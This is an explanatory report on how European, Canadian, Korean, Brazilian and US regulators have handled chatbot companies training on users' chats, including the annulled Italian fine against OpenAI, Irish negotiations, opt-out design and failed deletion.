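Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. Two of the six that the regulation lists realistically fit training on chats: the user's consent and the company's "legitimate interest". A company that chooses legitimate interest has to pass a test with three parts, which appear in the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Irish regulator's review of its work on AI. For Maria Keller's question about her ferritin, the company would have to establish:

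- that it has a lawful and real interest, such as making its chatbot more accurate
- that it needs her chat for this and couldn't get the same result with less personal data
- that her interests don't outweigh its own, considering how sensitive the chat is, what she expected when she typed it and how easily she can object

Companies prefer legitimate interest because it lets them use everyone's chats except those of people who object. If they relied on consent, they would have to leave out everyone who didn't answer, and a box ticked in advance wouldn't count as consent. They also couldn't ask people who are only mentioned in chats, such as Maria's mother. The privacy group noyb argues that wanting data for a product can't justify using chats this way and that companies must ask for consent. The EDPB, however, accepted in its Opinion 28/2024 that companies can rely on legitimate interest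 for AI models if they pass the test.

Passing it may not be enough for Maria's chat, because legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions to the GDPR's ban on processing health data. Before training on her blood value, a company would also need an exception such as her explicit consent. A filter that masks names wouldn't remove that value. This looks like the weakest point in the case for training by default.

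Italy's regulator, the Garante, was the first to act against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats and exposed some paying subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took the service offline there. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. One was to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training and to rely on either consent or legitimate interest instead. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, and ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April.

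The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), found that OpenAI couldn't show it had identified any legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI finished the first draft of its legitimate interest assessment almost three months later, on 24 February 2023. It replied that the GDPR hadn't applied to it at launch, and that it was a small research organisation that hadn't foreseen running a major consumer service. The Garante answered that a company has to follow the law even before its product succeeds. It didn't decide whether legitimate interest was a good enough basis, and passed that question to Ireland.

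The fine had three parts:

| Fault | Amount |
|---|---|
| No documented legal basis, poor notice and no age checks | €9 million |
| Failing to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante | €0.32 million |
| Failing to run an information campaign as ordered | €5.68 million |

The total was about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% for the most serious violations, which would have been about €38 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period. South Korea's regulator had fined OpenAI only 3.6 million won, roughly €2,500, for reporting the same breach late.

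### Why the Italian fine fell

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the whole decision without examining any of the alleged faults. It based the annulment on the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule. If a company has only one EU base, the regulator in that country leads on cases that affect people in several countries.

OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. It then set up an Irish company and emailed users that this company would become the controller for people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, according to ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. The change took effect on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its penalty proceedings in January but didn't decide until November.

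The Garante argued that it could still punish faults completed before February, such as launching without a legal basis. It sent Ireland only the parts of the case about continuing faults. The court found no support for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless there is already a final decision. It added that regulators would otherwise have to decide what kind of fault a company had committed before they knew which regulator could judge it. Other national regulators had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

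This reading of the rules is hard to fault, and it spares companies a separate fine in each country. But it also lets a company under investigation move the case to another country by opening an office there. The law firm ADVANT Nctm calls the choice of country a "strategic lever" in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), and expects Ireland to take up the original allegations. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* describes the annulled penalty as the only GDPR fine imposed on a generative AI launch, though the Garante also fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, in 2025.

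The other European investigations of ChatGPT produced less. The EDPB set up a taskforce in April 2023 to help national regulators coordinate them. Its report of 23 May 2024 offered only "preliminary views", as William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* notes. The most useful one for users was that a company can't shift its duties to them by saying in its terms that they are responsible for what they type. According to a footnote, cases about continuing faults should go to Ireland. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) suggests that this may have absorbed or frozen several national investigations.

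### Ireland's negotiated results

Ireland's Data Protection Commission now supervises most of the large chatbot companies in Europe, mainly by talking to them before they launch a product. It calls this voluntary process a "quasi-regulatory sandbox" and distinguishes it from formal inquiries.

The Irish regulator took a tougher approach in August 2024, when it went to the High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to suspend the training, according to Hayes Solicitors' *DPC publishes its annual report for 2024*, and later made that commitment permanent for the posts it had collected that summer. noyb had filed complaints against X in nine countries, asking what would happen to data already in the model. The settlement left that question unresolved, and in April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into the training. It had also opened an inquiry into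 one of Google's AI models in September 2024, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2024*.

The strongest Irish statement on private messages is the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December. According to the statement, several companies had planned to train on messages that their AI agents could reach in users' email and messaging accounts, but dropped the plans after the regulator told them that this would break the GDPR. If Maria connected an agent to her email, it could read what farmers had written to her about their animals and debts without their knowledge.

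The result came before any harm was done, which a fine can't achieve. But the statement doesn't name the companies, so Maria can't tell whether hers is included. It also doesn't cover ordinary chats with an assistant, which are private too. The regulator says only that companies may not train on health data and other sensitive categories unless they fully comply with the GDPR, and that several have promised not to.

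German judges have looked more closely at the three-part test, but in a case about public posts. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne, which let Meta train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts in May 2025, accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and could not pursue it as effectively with less data. It gave weight to the fact that search engines could find the posts anyway and that users could make them private or object. Because the proceedings were urgent, the court assessed the case only provisionally. A chatbot company could cite the ruling to argue that training can be a legitimate interest. The court's other reasoning would help the company much less, because search engines don't find Maria's chat and she never meant the public to read it.

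### What Canada and South Korea found

Canada's federal privacy regulator and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the most detailed investigation of ChatGPT on 6 May 2026. They interviewed OpenAI employees and tested the service in a laboratory. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the early ChatGPT. The regulators found that OpenAI had no valid consent to train these models on personal information from websites, because people who had posted in a forum years earlier couldn't have expected this use.

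OpenAI argued that news coverage had alerted people, who could then have read about its practices on its website. The regulators called this speculative and said it put too much of the burden on individuals. They also cited Canadian case law under which consent can fail if people don't know they can opt out. This matters for chatbots generally because most regular users in Grosse and Ebert's British survey didn't know they could opt out.

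The four regulators disagreed about whether OpenAI had resolved the complaint. The federal office considered it conditionally resolved because OpenAI had retired the old models, now masks personal details in data from websites and licensed collections, and promised further changes. British Columbia and Alberta considered it unresolved because their laws set different conditions for consent. Quebec accepted OpenAI's remedies on some points but not on consent. Its criticism covered chats as well as websites.

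The federal office also reasoned that people now know more about AI and are therefore more likely to expect companies to train on public information. This reasoning is uncomfortable because a company could make a practice acceptable by doing it for long enough. But the office relied on the new safeguards too. It can only make recommendations, not issue binding orders.

South Korea dealt with private conversations much earlier. In April 2021 its Personal Information Protection Commission fined the start-up Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. The company had trained its chatbot Iruda on 9.4 billion messages that about 600,000 people had uploaded to its other apps, including one that analysed romantic relationships. The apps' terms mentioned "developing new services", but the commission held that users could not have understood from this that their messages would train a chatbot.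 OpenAI and Google describe training much more clearly today, but the case is still a useful precedent against vague phrases such as "improving our services". It is also closer to Maria's situation than most of the European cases about public posts.

### Poor notice

Regulators have found it easier to prove poor notice than an invalid legal basis, because anyone can read a privacy policy. The Garante found that OpenAI's March 2023 policy was available only in English. The sign-up page put the link where people couldn't read the policy before entering their details. The policy also didn't tell users or anyone else that OpenAI trained models on their data. OpenAI fixed most of this within weeks of the ban.

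OpenAI complied less well with the order to run an information campaign. The Garante wanted it to tell Italians through radio, television, newspapers and the internet that it had probably collected their data for training, and that its website now offered a detailed notice and a tool for having the data deleted. The Garante had to approve the content first. OpenAI instead arranged an interview with its chief technology officer in one newspaper and bought space in two, without consulting the regulator. This is why the Garante fined OpenAI far more for the campaign than for failing to report the breach. In its 2024 decision, the Garante ordered another, six-month campaign, but the Rome court cancelled that too.

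The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI's privacy policy didn't mention training until June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's launch, and had no French version until May 2024. They wanted OpenAI to publish a readable overview of the main kinds of content it trains on. OpenAI objected that more detail would burden companies and do little for individuals, but agreed to explain that its sources include blogs and other public posts.

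According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, OpenAI also promised to warn people who use ChatGPT on the web without signing in that it may review their chats and train on them. The warning has to appear before they type their first message, and OpenAI had until early August 2026 to add it. This is about the right time to warn people, because they may not see a notice on a help page until after they have shared something sensitive, such as blood test results.

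In March 2024 the South Korean commission published the results of an inspection of six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. It recommended that the companies tell users clearly when people read their questions and make it easy to delete what they had typed. When news of OpenAI's Project Lily appeared two and a half years later, many users apparently still didn't know that people could read their questions.

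American regulators judge notice under consumer protection law, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that they could break this law if they started training on people's data and announced it only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms. Such a change would be risky because the company hides it and applies it to data that people handed over under older promises. Anthropic did neither when it changed its terms in 2025, since it showed users a pop-up and didn't train on old chats unless someone resumed them. Microsoft's later additions to its list of training data would be more open to challenge if it applied them to files that people had uploaded under the earlier terms, but its published terms don't show that it did.

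The FTC has since begun to investigate chatbot companies directly. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, and that it reportedly wanted documents on privacy policies as well as safety incidents. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that either company misled anyone, but it could bring out internal documents that users can't obtain themselves, showing whether the companies keep opted-out conversations out of training.

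### Opt-outs that are hard to use

A company that relies on legitimate interest has to let people object. Under the GDPR's ordinary right to object, Maria has to give grounds relating to her particular situation, and the company may continue if it can demonstrate compelling reasons. The settings in ChatGPT and Gemini let her opt out without giving a reason. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 treats such an unconditional opt-out as a safeguard that can help a company pass the balancing part of the legitimate interest test.

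A trained model can't reliably forget a chat, so an objection works fully only if it arrives before training starts. People therefore need a notice they will see and enough time to respond. In 2023, Italy's regulator also required an objection tool for people who had never used ChatGPT.

In June 2024 noyb filed complaints in 11 countries about Meta's AI training plans, objecting among other things that the objection form was hard to find and asked people for their reasons. Meta paused its European training at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). When it resumed in May 2025, it had simplified the form and given people longer to use it. Users received notifications in Facebook and Instagram, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI*. The DPC required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked. People can object to LinkedIn's AI training through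 either a switch in their settings or a form, according to the *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*.

Brazil went further and stopped the training at the outset. On 2 July 2024 its data protection authority, the ANPD, suspended Meta's new privacy policy and threatened to fine the company 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply. The ANPD suspected that Meta lacked a valid legal basis, had explained too little and had made it too hard for people to object. Meta called the decision a step backwards for innovation. The ANPD lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify people by email and in its apps and to offer a simpler objection form. The dispute took two months, while the Italian case took three years and ended without a ruling on the merits. A temporary ban seems to change an opt-out faster than a fine does, perhaps because the company can't use the data during the dispute.

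DeepSeek's app originally gave users no way to refuse training on what they typed. The company withdrew the app from Korean app stores in February 2025 and added an opt-out during South Korea's investigation.

California regulates how companies present privacy choices in unusual detail. Under its privacy regulations, the more private option may not take more steps than the less private one, and agreement obtained through manipulative design doesn't count as consent. In March 2025 the state's privacy agency fined the car maker Honda $632,500, partly because its website required two steps to refuse advertising cookies and only one to allow them.

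These design rules would help Maria only where the law already requires a choice. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people a right to opt out of the sale or sharing of their data, but not a general right to keep a company from training its own models on that data. If the rules applied to every chatbot setting, training by default would probably violate them, because users allow it without taking any steps.

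### Failed deletion

The clearest case of a company keeping data that people had tried to delete concerns Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. In May 2023 the FTC and the US Department of Justice accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely by default. They alleged that when parents asked for deletion, Amazon erased the recordings but kept written transcripts in some of its databases. They alleged that it also failed to delete some location data on request, for both adults and children. They also noted that the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children.

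Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The settlement required it to delete inactive child accounts and certain recordings and location data, and barred it from using data covered by deletion requests to improve its products. Chatbot companies should take the allegation about transcripts seriously, because a memory note or de-identified copy can remain after a chat is deleted, much as Amazon allegedly kept transcripts of deleted recordings. But the FTC's case rested on what Amazon had told parents. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that some copies survive deletion, so a similar case against them would be harder to win.

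In 2025 the EDPB coordinated a review of the right to erasure, in which 32 European authorities examined several hundred organisations of all sizes. Some authorities opened formal investigations, while most sent questionnaires. The authorities found that many organisations had no proper internal procedure for requests, struggled to decide how long to keep data and didn't know how to deal with backups. Some organisations anonymised data instead of deleting it, but their methods were too weak to prevent people from being identified. The review wasn't about chatbots, and organisations that answer a questionnaire may describe their practices too favourably. However, chatbot companies' own promises are vaguest on two of the same issues, backups and "de-identified" copies.

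The Canadian investigation found that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without rules for when to delete data. OpenAI has since adopted retention schedules. It also promised to confirm by early November 2026 that it had restricted access to training collections it no longer uses, and to review regularly whether it still needs them, but it did not promise to delete them. South Korea's privacy commission was stricter with DeepSeek, which had sent what Korean users typed to a company affiliated with ByteDance. In April 2025, the commission told DeepSeek to have that text destroyed.

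Chatbots also make false statements about people. In 2025 noyb complained in Norway on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his children. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it can now block specific details about a public figure from appearing in answers, though the model may still contain them.

### Weak protection of children

In March 2023 OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT, but the company did not check users' ages. Among its conditions for lifting the ban, the Garante demanded an immediate age gate and a plan by the end of May for verifying ages. OpenAI first asked users for a date of birth, which children could falsify. It later chose an outside company, Yoti, to check ages by identity document or selfie without passing the data on.

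According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Yoti's age estimates from selfies were wrong by 1.79 years on average. Many 12-year-olds would therefore pass as 13, and some 14-year-olds would fail and have to show a document. A service can allow for this by setting a higher threshold, but then more people who are old enough have to identify themselves. Age checks protect children but reduce everyone's privacy somewhat, and the loss is greater with a chatbot that people use because nobody knows who they are.

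In February 2023 the Garante also blocked Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. In April 2025 it fined Replika's American maker, Luka, €5 million for lacking a legal basis for using personal data, explaining its practices badly and failing to check ages. In Brazil, Meta agreed not to train on the data of people under 18 while the authority examined the matter. Scatter Lab's fine in South Korea was partly for using the data of about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

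In February 2026, the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had apparently made with Grok. GRC Report's *Ireland Steps Into Expanding European Probe of Grok & AI-Generated Harm* lists data protection by design and by default among the rules under review. The inquiry could therefore produce one of the first decisions on what Article 25 requires of a chatbot, although it would concern Grok's images, not its training setting. In the United States, the FTC ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and what they do with personal information from the conversations. The orders were part of a study and didn't accuse any company of breaking the law.

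### How the proposed EU amendments would change this

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU has already adopted the package's changes to the AI Act, but those to the GDPR are still pending. Besides narrowing the definition of personal data, the proposal contains three changes that matter for chats:

- Companies could expressly rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, unless another law requires consent or the person's interests outweigh theirs. They would have to limit the data, explain more and offer an unconditional right to object.
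- A new exception would cover health data and other sensitive data that remain in training collections despite a company's efforts to avoid them. The company would have to remove what it finds, or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the model's answers.
- Companies could refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data.

The first change would alter the law less than one might expect from the debate, because the EDPB already accepts legitimate interest in principle and the balancing test would remain. The unconditional right to object would even improve on Maria's current right, because she would no longer depend on a company's goodwill to opt out without giving reasons.

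The exception for sensitive data would matter more, because it would remove the best legal argument against training on her ferritin value. Its effect would depend largely on what counts as an effort to avoid such data. A company that invites people to discuss their health and then trains on the chats can hardly claim that it included blood values by accident. The change to access requests would make it harder for researchers and journalists to find out what companies hold.

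### What regulators have left open

The basic question about default training is now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, along with whatever remains of the Italian case. An Irish commissioner said in April 2026 that the regulator can review whether AI companies apply the balancing test correctly (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*). The commission could settle the question with a published decision, but its preference for negotiation makes this less likely. When it handled the Dutch user's complaint about OpenAI's training data, it considered such disputes "particularly suitable" for a friendly settlement. A settlement may well suit the person who complained, but it gives later complainants no ruling to rely on.

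Nobody has yet decided whether an opt-out must also cover chats stored before the user objected. Anthropic's opt-out covers them, but OpenAI's doesn't. No regulator has ruled on whether Google may tie the training setting to chat history, so that people who refuse training lose their history too. Under the GDPR, consent is doubtful if people lose something unrelated by refusing, but it is less clear how far the same principle applies to objections. Regulators can order a company to delete a whole model, but none has said when one person's erasure request should extend to the model's weights.

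Regulators have also done little to check whether the controls work. The Canadian team tested ChatGPT's data export but relied on OpenAI's own evaluations of the filter that masks personal details. No regulator appears to have published a test of whether opted-out chats stay out of the training files, although European regulators have the power to inspect those files.
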